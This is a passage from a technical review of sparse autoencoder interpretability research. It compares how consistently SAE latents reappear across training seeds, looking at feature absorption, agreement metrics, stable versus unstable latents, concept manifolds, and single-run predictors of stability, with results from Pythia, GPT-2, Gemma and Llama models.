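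For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error so that activation dimensions that mix many features count less. In practice, they set the weights using each dimension's variance. In their synthetic test, this reduced the error in the feature strengths when many features were active. On Pythia 160M, they measured how well a verbal description of a latent predicts when it is active. The weighted SAEs scored 3.8 percentage points higher on average across 12 layers, with gains between 0.8 and 6.9 points.

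Those scores measure how easy the latents are to describe, not whether they match true features. Weighting also can't help in the shrinking example, because the reconstruction error there is zero under any weights. The same is true of the parent and child example, where both dictionaries still have zero error and the L1 penalty is still lower for the blend.

### Agreement on the wrong dictionary

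In the parent-child example, a and (a + b)/√2 are the only pair of directions with the lowest L1 penalty, so every perfectly trained run would learn them instead of a and b, and training more seeds would not reveal the mistake. The agreement between runs (PW-MCC) would be 1, but the match with the true features (GT-MCC) would be only 0.85, because (a + b)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with b.

Real runs may agree less, since Song and colleagues found that agreement drops when k is much too small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several seeds per setting but did not compare the resulting dictionaries, so it is unclear how closely the mixed latents of different runs match.

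A single run may contain better clues, because absorption makes the parent's encoder and decoder point in different directions. In the example, the encoder points along a − b and the decoder along a, so their cosine is 0.71. In the absorption study, Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch could help detect absorption, but warn that it can have other causes.

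## Same data, different seeds

Perfectly trained SAEs can all learn the same wrong dictionary. Real training is imperfect, so experiments are needed to show how closely runs agree when only their random starting weights, or seed, differ. The first experiments on language models found a lot of agreement.

### Early reports of agreement

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activations from GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The SAEs used a ReLU, an L1 penalty, 46,080 latents and about 410 million training tokens. In the standard SAE that the researchers examined most closely, about 26,000 latents were still alive after training.

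"Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning" compares three losses for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2. The standard loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations. The end-to-end loss inserts the reconstruction into GPT-2 and penalises any change in the model's predictions. The third loss adds to the end-to-end loss a penalty for errors in the activations of later layers. The paper matches each latent's decoder vector to the most similar one in a run with another seed. Standard SAEs and those trained with the third loss learned similar features from both seeds, but purely end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones.

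Braun's team concluded that many different sets of end-to-end features lead to the same predictions, which would make them equally good solutions to the training objective. For example, if the rest of the network ignores some direction, a decoder vector can contain more or less of it without changing the predictions, and how much it contains depends on the random initialization. The third loss probably removes much of this freedom, because changes to the residual stream carry over to later layers.

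Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measured the agreement between standard SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They also used GPT-2 small, a ReLU and an L1 penalty, with 300 million training tokens and dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. When two SAEs had the same size, 94% of latents had a neighbour in the other SAE with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7, a measure that ignores the encoder.

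### Nine runs on one layer

Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of Pythia 160M's sixth MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). Each run used the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training text in the same order.

Only 42% of latents counted as shared under the strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. The cosine similarities formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. Latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the rest.

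The 42% figure appears in both Paulo and Belrose's January 2025 preprint and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026. The published version omits the preprint's remark that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. A blog post by EleutherAI, where both researchers worked, gives the shared portion as about 53%. Neither version of the paper explains the difference.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would be unmatched after eight comparisons (0.58⁸ = 0.013). Some latents must therefore be far more reproducible than others.

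The unmatched share fell slowly as the researchers added runs. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many runs were added, but nine runs are too few to establish such a limit.

### What changes the overlap

Paulo and Belrose also varied the training recipe and the network.

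| Change | Share of latents found in both runs |
|---|---|
| More latents | falls |
| More active latents per input (larger k) | falls |
| Longer training | rises |
| Early or last layers instead of middle layers | falls |
| L1 penalty instead of TopK, on GPT-2 | rises |

The L1 group included both ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed, even at equal sparsity. The lowest overlap was 30%, for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on one of Llama 3 8B's MLPs. These SAEs had roughly as many latents per activation dimension as those for smaller networks, but both the network and the total number of latents were larger, so it is unclear which contributed more to the low overlap.

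The researchers doubt that feature absorption is the main cause. Fewer active latents and longer training worsen absorption but reduce seed dependence. Only the total number of latents affects both in the same direction. They found no absorption in their MLP SAEs, but they caution that the available test targets the residual stream. Absorption can also make every run learn the same wrong latent, so they have no strong reason to expect it to cause disagreement between runs.

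Paulo and Belrose suggest that earlier studies found much more agreement because they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. Their comparison on GPT-2 supports the ReLU explanation. Dictionary size is a less convincing explanation, because the SAEs of Braun and colleagues started with more latents than the 32,768 in the Pythia SAEs, and even their 26,000 living latents are not far below that number. Leask and colleagues included dictionaries three times as large as the Pythia ones.

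Other differences between the studies don't explain the gap either. When Paulo and Belrose replaced one-to-one matching with nearest neighbours, the 42% overlap hardly changed. Their Pythia SAEs also trained on about 20 times as many tokens as the earlier SAEs, which should have increased the overlap.

Very small SAEs do seem to be more stable across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an SAE with only 15 latents, which sorts sentences from a reasoning model into types. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) had a match with a cosine above 0.7, and the mean cosine was 0.886. This fits the trend, but finding 15 broad categories is much easier than finding tens of thousands of features.

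### Explanations of the unmatched latents

If unmatched latents were just noise, researchers could discard them. To see whether they had a clear meaning, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write a short description of each latent from 40 examples of its activity. The model then used the description to judge which of 200 text sequences activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of latents below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

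Latents that appeared in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. For instance, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, which scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it, and its vague description scored 0.56. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical. They conclude that any single run probably misses some interpretable features.

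However, a good description does not show that the network uses the feature. Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, warn that high average scores of this kind don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered anything the network learned. Also, if a latent is missing from the other SAE, the information it represents may still be there. The other SAE might represent the same citations with one latent for country names and another for legal references, neither of which would closely match the original latent.

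### Poor solutions or equally good ones?

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss, which has many local optima. In the published version, they add that TopK may make this worse because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the weights can swap one active latent for another, so the reconstruction can jump.

The loss is non-convex, so the runs may have stopped at spurious minima, or they may have found different dictionaries that tie for the lowest loss. The paper doesn't compare the final losses of different seeds, so we can't tell from this experiment which happened.

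If one run's final loss is well above another's, that run must have stopped at a poor solution. Similar losses are harder to interpret, because two runs can get stuck at different poor solutions with about the same loss. A stronger test than comparing losses would replace some of one SAE's unmatched latents with unmatched latents from another SAE, then continue training. If the loss settled clearly below its value before the swap, the original SAE had been stuck at a poor solution.

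Experiments with different training recipes provide some indirect evidence about why runs disagree. Longer training brought the runs closer together, which would not happen for latents that were exactly tied, so part of the disagreement probably came from unfinished training. The effects of k and dictionary size could come from ties or from unfinished training. Codes are less likely to be unique when more latents are active, and surplus latents can differ freely between runs, but a larger dictionary may also be harder to train. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents reflect low-dimensional subspaces that recur between runs, which fits a tie better than a failure of training.

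### A theorem and a synthetic test

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, the published version of their position paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders can achieve high consistency with the right design and settings. They support this with a theorem, tests on synthetic data and results on language models.

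The theorem builds on Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness result, which requires the spark condition. Song's team derive that condition from a round-trip test, which decodes a k-sparse code f into an activation, encodes that activation, and checks that the result is f. If two different k-sparse codes decoded to the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them, so the other would fail the test. An SAE that passes for every k-sparse code therefore satisfies the spark condition.

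But no TopK SAE with more latents than dimensions can pass this test exactly once k is 2 or more. The encoder's reading for one latent could not depend on the strength of any other latent, so each row of the encoder would have to be perpendicular to every decoder vector except its own. This requires the decoder vectors to be linearly independent, and a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 linearly independent vectors. With superposition, the condition can hold only approximately, but the proof covers only the exact case. Song and his co-authors accept that high agreement on a real network is evidence of approximate consistency and does not guarantee identifiability.

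The paper's main synthetic test checks whether agreement between runs (PW-MCC) tracks the match with the true features (GT-MCC). The true features are 16 random directions in eight dimensions, with three active per input, and the SAEs have 16 latents. TopK SAEs with the correct k reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. For both types, PW-MCC tracked GT-MCC during training and ended at a similar value. The ReLU SAEs peaked at 0.72 and then declined on both measures.

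The low score is less informative than it looks. In eight dimensions, two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would score roughly 0.6, because one-to-one matching picks the pairs that happen to be close. The ReLU SAEs therefore did little better than chance. The data may also have put them at a disadvantage. The feature strengths were Gaussian, so about half were negative, but a ReLU latent that is off when its feature is absent can represent only one sign.

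In another experiment, agreement between seeds rose without better recovery of the features. Song and colleagues placed 800 features in 20 dimensions and trained SAEs with 80 latents and k = 8. They then divided the features into equal groups and drew each input's active features from a single group.

| Number of groups | Match with the true features (GT-MCC) | Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|
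| 1 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| 10 | 0.747 | 0.634 |
| 50 | 0.740 | 0.651 |
| 100 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

With 100 groups, each group has eight features, and every input from a group contains all eight. If the strengths are Gaussian, as in the main test, the data determine each group's eight-dimensional space but not the individual directions within it. Runs nevertheless agreed with each other most in this case. The match with the true features throughout is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a random direction in 20 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.67 with the closest of 800 others.

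The match with the true features dropped faster when k was too small than when it was too large. Song's team therefore suggest erring on the high side when the true number is uncertain, with k about 1.2 to 1.5 times that number. They also warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too small and the runs are consistently missing something.

### Consistency on language models

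Chance matches are much weaker in 768 dimensions, so high scores on language models are less likely to be due to chance. Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on 500 million tokens, using the residual stream of one layer each in Pythia 160M and Gemma-2-2B. They used 16,384 latents and three seeds for Pythia, and 65,536 latents and two seeds for Gemma. One type, P-Anneal, starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into something closer to a penalty on the number of active latents.

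| SAE | PW-MCC on Pythia 160M | PW-MCC on Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These results are best cases because, for each type, the team tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest agreement. That is a fair way to show what is achievable, but an SAE with settings chosen for another purpose may be less consistent. On Pythia, TopK had the highest agreement at k = 20, the smallest value they tried, so a smaller k might have scored higher.

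The most consistent setting may not have the cleanest features. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs trained with different seeds agreed most at k = 80, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence from the same network suggests that latents start to mix features when fewer than about 200 are active.

The ranking also contradicts Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Dead latents may explain part of the reversal. Many latents in Song's ReLU SAEs were dead or almost never active, while the TopK SAEs had few such latents. PW-MCC averages over all latents, including dead ones. If 40% of the latents were dead and matched at a cosine of about 0.1, the average would be 0.49 even if the rest averaged 0.75. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* deals with this by filtering out collapsed latents, those with an encoder-decoder cosine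 of 0.1 or less.

The ReLU recipes also differed. Song's version lets decoder vectors vary in length and includes their lengths in the penalty, whereas Braun and colleagues fixed the lengths at one. This difference and JumpReLU's rise from 0.49 on Pythia to 0.74 on Gemma are both reasons not to read either study as a general ranking of SAE types.

### Averages and shares

The average of 0.82 and the share of 42% measure different things, so the first can look far better than the second. Three invented pairs of runs show how much the two can differ.

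| Pair of runs | Cosines of matched latents | Average cosine | Share at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% at 0.95, 40% at 0.30 | 0.69 | 60% |
| B | all at 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| C | all at 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% |

Pairs A and B have the same average, although most latents in A have an excellent match and none in B do. Pairs B and C are almost identical, but their shares of matched latents are at opposite extremes because they fall on either side of the cut-off. Poor matches also add to the average, while in the share a cosine of 0.69 is counted the same as one of 0.

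The published numbers allow a rough conversion between the average cosine similarity and the share of pairs above 0.7. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, at least 42% of latents had the same partner in both matchings, because a latent had to meet that condition to count as shared. Latents with the same partner had an average cosine of 0.72 and the others 0.33, so the overall average was between 0.49 and 0.72. Song and colleagues report that 83% of matched pairs in their TopK SAEs on Pythia had a cosine of at least 0.58. With an overall average of 0.82, the share above 0.7 must have been between about 54% and 83%.

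On either measure, Song's TopK SAEs agreed more than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the difference is smaller than the one between the headline numbers. Some of the remaining difference could come from the stricter rule, which also requires the encoders to match. Song's SAEs also had half as many latents and a k chosen for consistency, and Paulo and Belrose found that fewer latents and a smaller k raise the overlap.

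Song's team also checked whether similar decoder vectors have similar meanings. They had a language model write a description of each latent and rate the similarity of matched descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.58 averaged 8.28, while those below 0.113 averaged 1.71. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the difference is large. A researcher who trains a single SAE would have to worry about the other 17% of latents, which have a cosine below 0.58.

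### Common and rare features

How often a latent is active partly predicts whether it will reappear. Song and colleagues sorted the matched latents of two TopK SAEs on Pythia by activation frequency.

| Activations per million tokens | Number of latents | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

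They explain the pattern with synthetic data in which some groups of features are much more common than others, as words are in natural language. When an SAE had too few latents for all the features, the common groups received a disproportionate share of the latents. In one setting, a group twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many. Rare groups got too few latents to cover all their features, so different runs could learn different features from those groups.

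In a larger version with 400,000 features, the link between frequency and agreement was weak for SAEs with 80 or 160 latents, clearer with 1,000 and strong with 10,000. The researchers suggest that a very small SAE can represent only the most common groups well, while a larger one also has enough latents for moderately common groups. Adding latents can therefore raise agreement on some features even if average agreement falls.

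Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern on Pythia. The most frequently active latents tended to have counterparts in all eight other runs, and the rarest tended to have none. But many unmatched latents were active more often than the average latent with eight counterparts, so frequent activation doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear. A shortage of latents for rare features doesn't explain these cases.

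The features researchers most want to find may be rare. Song's team give minority groups, low-resource languages and infrequent behaviours as examples. Researchers who keep only the latents that recur across runs may discard these features.

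## Ninety-six runs and the features that return

With only two or three runs, you can't tell a latent that nearly always returns from one that returned by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent returned.

### Estimating the chance of a return

The researchers trained each SAE, with 16,384 latents and k = 64, on a billion tokens of activations from the residual stream at layer 7. Every run sampled the activations in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. The researchers chose one run as the anchor and compared its latents with those of the other 95. An anchor latent returned in another run if any of that run's decoder vectors had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The fraction of the 95 runs in which it returned estimates its reappearance probability, the chance that a newly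 trained SAE would contain a similar latent.

Gerasimov's team call a latent stable if this estimate is at least 0.95, and unstable if it is at most 0.05. A stable latent therefore has a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs, and an unstable one in at most 4. Using this many runs makes the labels fairly reliable. A latent with a true match probability of 0.9 would be labelled stable only about 3% of the time, but if there were only two other runs, it would have a match in both 81% of the time.

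About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The average reappearance probability across all latents was about 0.75, so the remaining 38% must average about 0.6. The paper concentrates on the stable and unstable latents rather than this middle group.

These shares are approximate. Another table in the same paper lists 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, with no explanation for the difference. The shares also depend on the layer. With 16,384 latents, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma-2-2B it never exceeded 4.2%. In Pythia 160M it reached 47% at layer 7 with 65,536 latents, but stayed below 14% in every other setting.

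### Stability and reconstruction

The researchers also compared types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, again with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
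| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gave by far the most stable latents, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose but contradicts the ranking of Song and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, because the L1 SAE with 62 active latents reconstructs much worse than a TopK SAE with 64. But the trade-off depends partly on how many latents may be active. With 91 active latents, the L1 SAE reconstructs almost as well as TopK with 32, and only 0.6% of its latents are unstable, compared with 5.3% for TopK. JumpReLU with 93 active latents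 explains as much variance as TopK with 80, and its share of unstable latents is about a third as large.

Within TopK, a larger k improved reconstruction but made the dictionary less stable, as Paulo and Belrose had found. TopK and BatchTopK gave nearly identical results, so it seems to matter little whether the limit on active features applies to each token or to a whole batch.

Gerasimov's team varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off near 8%. The stable share was still rising at the end, but ever more slowly. Unfinished training therefore explains little of the instability that remains after a billion tokens. Ties and spurious minima could each still explain the rest.

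### What unstable latents respond to

Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Combined with the shares above, these frequencies imply that about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are stable and only about 3 are unstable, even though unstable latents make up a tenth of the dictionary.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, described each latent using text on which it was active. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro" or end in "-el". Stable latents more often responded to meaning or grammar, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. These percentages exclude descriptions that predicted the latent's activity poorly.

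After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into stable and unstable groups with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. Descriptions of stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely as those of unstable latents to predict activity correctly in every test passage, though each latent had only 14 test passages.

To measure how much the latents matter, the researchers removed either N random stable latents or 4N random unstable ones, repeating the draw ten times for each comparison. The factor of four more than compensates for the lower frequency of unstable latents, since stable latents are active only about 2.4 times as often. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed the explained variance, while removing the stable ones reduced it substantially. The same pattern appeared when the researchers inserted the reduced reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how well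 the model predicted the next token.

Both measures are averages over all tokens, so they reveal little about a latent that matters a great deal on a few inputs. Song and colleagues worry about such rare features. The test shows that a typical unstable latent contributes little to GPT-2's overall predictions, but not whether some unstable latents represent something important.

### Building a dictionary from latents that return

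If stable latents account for most of an SAE's reconstruction, it should be possible to collect them from several runs. Gerasimov's team pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, skipping any latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool. They estimated how often each pooled latent reappeared across runs, then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most probable ones. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, this SAE reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. An SAE initialized with the least probable latents did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same time.

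Results on standard benchmarks were mixed, but the differences were small. The average score of the descriptions rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and the accuracy of single latents at detecting labelled properties rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Scores fell slightly on two tests of whether removing latents changes only the intended behaviour.

The method needs several complete training runs, though a modest number was enough for stable latents to dominate the new dictionary. The authors stress that they avoided a loss in reconstruction only by pooling and have not shown that a single run can do the same. Choosing latents for their stability makes some improvement inevitable, so a more demanding test would build two dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

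The brief further training also made some latents less stable. In one case, every selected latent started with a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3, but some ended below that. Some directions that other runs don't find therefore lower the reconstruction loss, which suggests that unstable latents aren't only noise.

### A shared region with different directions

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that unstable latents are different ways to divide up the same part of the activation space. They first measured how many dimensions this part has. The effective rank of a set of vectors is a count of the perpendicular directions that they use, with minor directions counting for less. To calculate it, stack the vectors into a matrix and take its singular values, which measure how far the vectors together extend along each of these directions. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives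 shares p₁, p₂, and so on, and the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38.

In equally large samples, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 500, or 65% of the full 768 dimensions, while stable latents had an effective rank of about 620, or 81%. For latents that returned in at most 1% of runs, it was about 450, or 59%. The unstable latents are therefore low-rank only relative to the stable ones.

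The researchers then checked whether the unstable latents of different runs use the same dimensions. They took the r main directions of one run's unstable decoder vectors and calculated what share of the squared length of another run's unstable vectors lay along them. They compared this with the share captured by the second run's own r main directions, which is the most that any r directions could capture. The two shares were close, so the unstable latents of different runs use nearly the same dimensions, even though few individual vectors match.

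This overlap is weak evidence by itself, because all the runs reconstruct the same activations and 500 dimensions is most of the space. In a more informative test, the team trained a linear classifier to separate a run's unstable latents from the rest of its dictionary, using only their decoder vectors. The classifier worked almost as well on other runs as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, and is at most 1) of about 0.73 for latents that never returned. Unstable latents therefore occupy a different region from other latents, and that region is similar across runs.

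A synthetic experiment tested whether a shared region can cause instability. It used 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, all at strength 1. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 generic features almost perfectly. The latents matched to the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and aligned poorly with the true directions. As a group, however, these latents used fewer dimensions than the others, and their subspaces were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

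At a cosine threshold of 0.7, many of the unstable latents must point largely out of the plane, perhaps because they mix in other features. If each run simply chose its own directions within the plane, matches would be more common than they are. A random direction in a plane has a 25% chance of reaching a cosine of 0.7 with a given one, so a run with 20 random directions there would include at least one match 99.7% of the time. Free choice of direction is a better explanation when the shared region has more dimensions. In ten dimensions, 20 random directions would include a match only about 15% of the time.

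The instability in this experiment also occurred even though the data contained information that distinguishes the individual features. If all features are equally likely, about a third of the inputs contain exactly one feature from the plane, and these inputs reveal that feature's direction once the other features are known. Gerasimov's team recovered some of the missing features this way. They selected inputs with one active unstable latent, subtracted the contribution of all the other latents, and sorted what was left into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the SAE's own latents did, so SAE training had failed to use some of the available information. However, the method requires knowing the number of features in the plane, and freezing the improved directions while retraining the encoder did not improve reconstruction.

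The paper claims to have found one mechanism that can produce unstable latents, but it doesn't claim that this mechanism produces all the unstable latents in real networks. It also notes that which latents fall into each of the two groups depends on the cut-offs for the cosine and the reappearance probability.

### Concepts that are not single directions

A shared region would arise naturally if a concept needs several dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values form a curve or surface, called a manifold, in activation space. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours form a curved surface on which similar colours lie close together. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" activations, the model's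 predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

An SAE can represent such a concept in several ways. A few latents can span the subspace that contains the curve, with the same latents active at every point on it. Bhalla's team call this capture. Alternatively, each latent can cover one part of the curve, so that one responds to Monday and another to Thursday. The SAE can also mix the two, so that many overlapping latents are active but no small group accounts for the whole concept. The team call this dilution.

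Capture and tiling both leave room for choice, because any two suitable directions span a plane and the tiles can start anywhere on a loop. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains why SAEs with different seeds learn different latents, but they don't test this by comparing seeds in the main part of the paper. A simple loop would not be enough to explain it. If two runs each place four evenly spaced latents around a circle centred on the origin, every latent has a cosine of at least 0.707 with one in the other run, so all count as matches. With three latents per run, the cosine can fall to 0.5. Like the shared regions, concept manifolds explain instability best if they occupy more than a few dimensions or if few latents cover them.

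The paper does show that SAEs fragment these concepts. The team trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the number of latents needed to reconstruct each manifold was well above the manifold's dimension. To represent years, most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. In synthetic data with 48 manifolds and four active latents per input, a compact group of latents captured each manifold best when the SAE's k was also about four. Larger values led to dilution, which may be one reason a larger k makes dictionaries less stable.

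Bhalla's team also prove that capture is possible under certain conditions, but the theorem assumes an ideal procedure for finding the codes instead of the trained encoder. It also requires the decoder vectors to meet the classical limit on mutual coherence. Even for a plane, this means that every pair must have an absolute cosine below 1/3.

If a group of latents represents a concept, comparing latents one by one can miss agreement between runs. Decoder vectors are a poor guide to which latents belong together, because latents that cover opposite sides of a loop point in different directions. Bhalla's team had more success with a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together and which tend not to be. They used it on one SAE and found groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, and one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, which they had not been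 looking for.

### Latents from an untrained network

Heap and colleagues based their warning about description scores on SAEs trained on Pythia models whose weights they had randomised in several ways. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated the latent. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models. They were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token fresh random numbers, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

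The descriptions differed more in content than in quality. Latents in the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, such as the word "small", which made them easy to describe. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap's team therefore don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones. The scores separated trained from random models more clearly among the smallest models.

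Reappearance probability distinguished trained from random networks well in a similar test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents became unstable, across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Many of these latents still had high-scoring descriptions. The drop in stability shows that SAE training does not produce stable latents from just any activations.

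In the abstract on the ICML website, Gerasimov and colleagues recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The random network supports using it as a null check, a test that a meaningless result should fail. As a filter for individual latents, it makes errors in both directions. An SAE that blends a parent feature with its child can return the same wrong latent in every run, so that latent passes, while latents that each cover part of a real concept can fail.

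### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to use a single run to predict which latents are stable. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents each on the smallest Pythia model, which has 512-dimensional activations. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had none. They left out latents with one match and those that were almost never active.

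Their classifier uses six statistics that need little compute, including how often a latent is active, how strongly it activates, and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. Another, neighbour crowding, is the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and the ten most similar ones in the same dictionary. The classifier is scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so guessing scores 0.5.

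| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All six statistics | 0.869 |
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 |
| Contribution to reconstruction | 0.802 |
| Average strength when active | 0.780 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 |

These figures are for k = 64 and a billion training tokens. Frequency, which Song and colleagues had linked to consistency, adds almost no information once the other statistics are known.

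Latents with close neighbours were more likely to return in other runs, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. They had thought that every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas runs could settle on different directions in a crowded region. They suggest that crowded regions may correspond to important concepts that every run represents with many latents, while some isolated latents may arise by chance from the starting weights.

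Crowding and stability both depend on cosines between decoder vectors, so the link between them could have been an artefact if latents in crowded regions were matching neighbours of their true counterparts. Lim's team checked this by comparing the latents' activity on the same text. The activation strengths of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. The correlation was higher in the most crowded tenth of latents (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87).

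In another control, the researchers randomly rotated the other run's entire dictionary, which keeps the spacing between its vectors but destroys any real correspondence with the first run. No latent then had a match at 0.7. When they instead labelled the latents with the best remaining matches as stable, crowding predicted these labels no better than chance. Without the rotation, crowding predicted stability more accurately with five runs than with three, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on the small number of seeds.

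The activity test shows that the matches of stable latents are real, and Lim's team take this as evidence against the idea that latents match only because they share a subspace. But Gerasimov's team used shared subspaces to explain the latents that fail to match, and the test doesn't cover those. The two findings are also geometrically compatible, because a subspace of 500 out of 768 dimensions has plenty of room for a set of latents with no close neighbours.

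The classifier also worked on other models. Trained on the smallest Pythia, it scored 0.846 on Pythia 160M, compared with 0.852 for a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the statistics to fit the new model, and 0.414, worse than guessing, when they didn't. It transferred less well between training lengths, scoring 0.697 when trained on SAEs at 50 million tokens and tested on the same runs at a billion.

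Only 3.4% of latents were stable at k = 256, compared with 64% at k = 64. Most latents were dead at k = 256, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Lim's team don't identify the cause. In 512 dimensions, k = 256 is the largest value at which even a random dictionary gives unique codes, so part of the cause may be that almost any activation has many nearly equivalent codes.

Like Gerasimov's team, Lim's team used the same order of training data in every run, so neither study shows whether the stable latents would still appear if the order changed.

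### A finding that need not depend on particular latents

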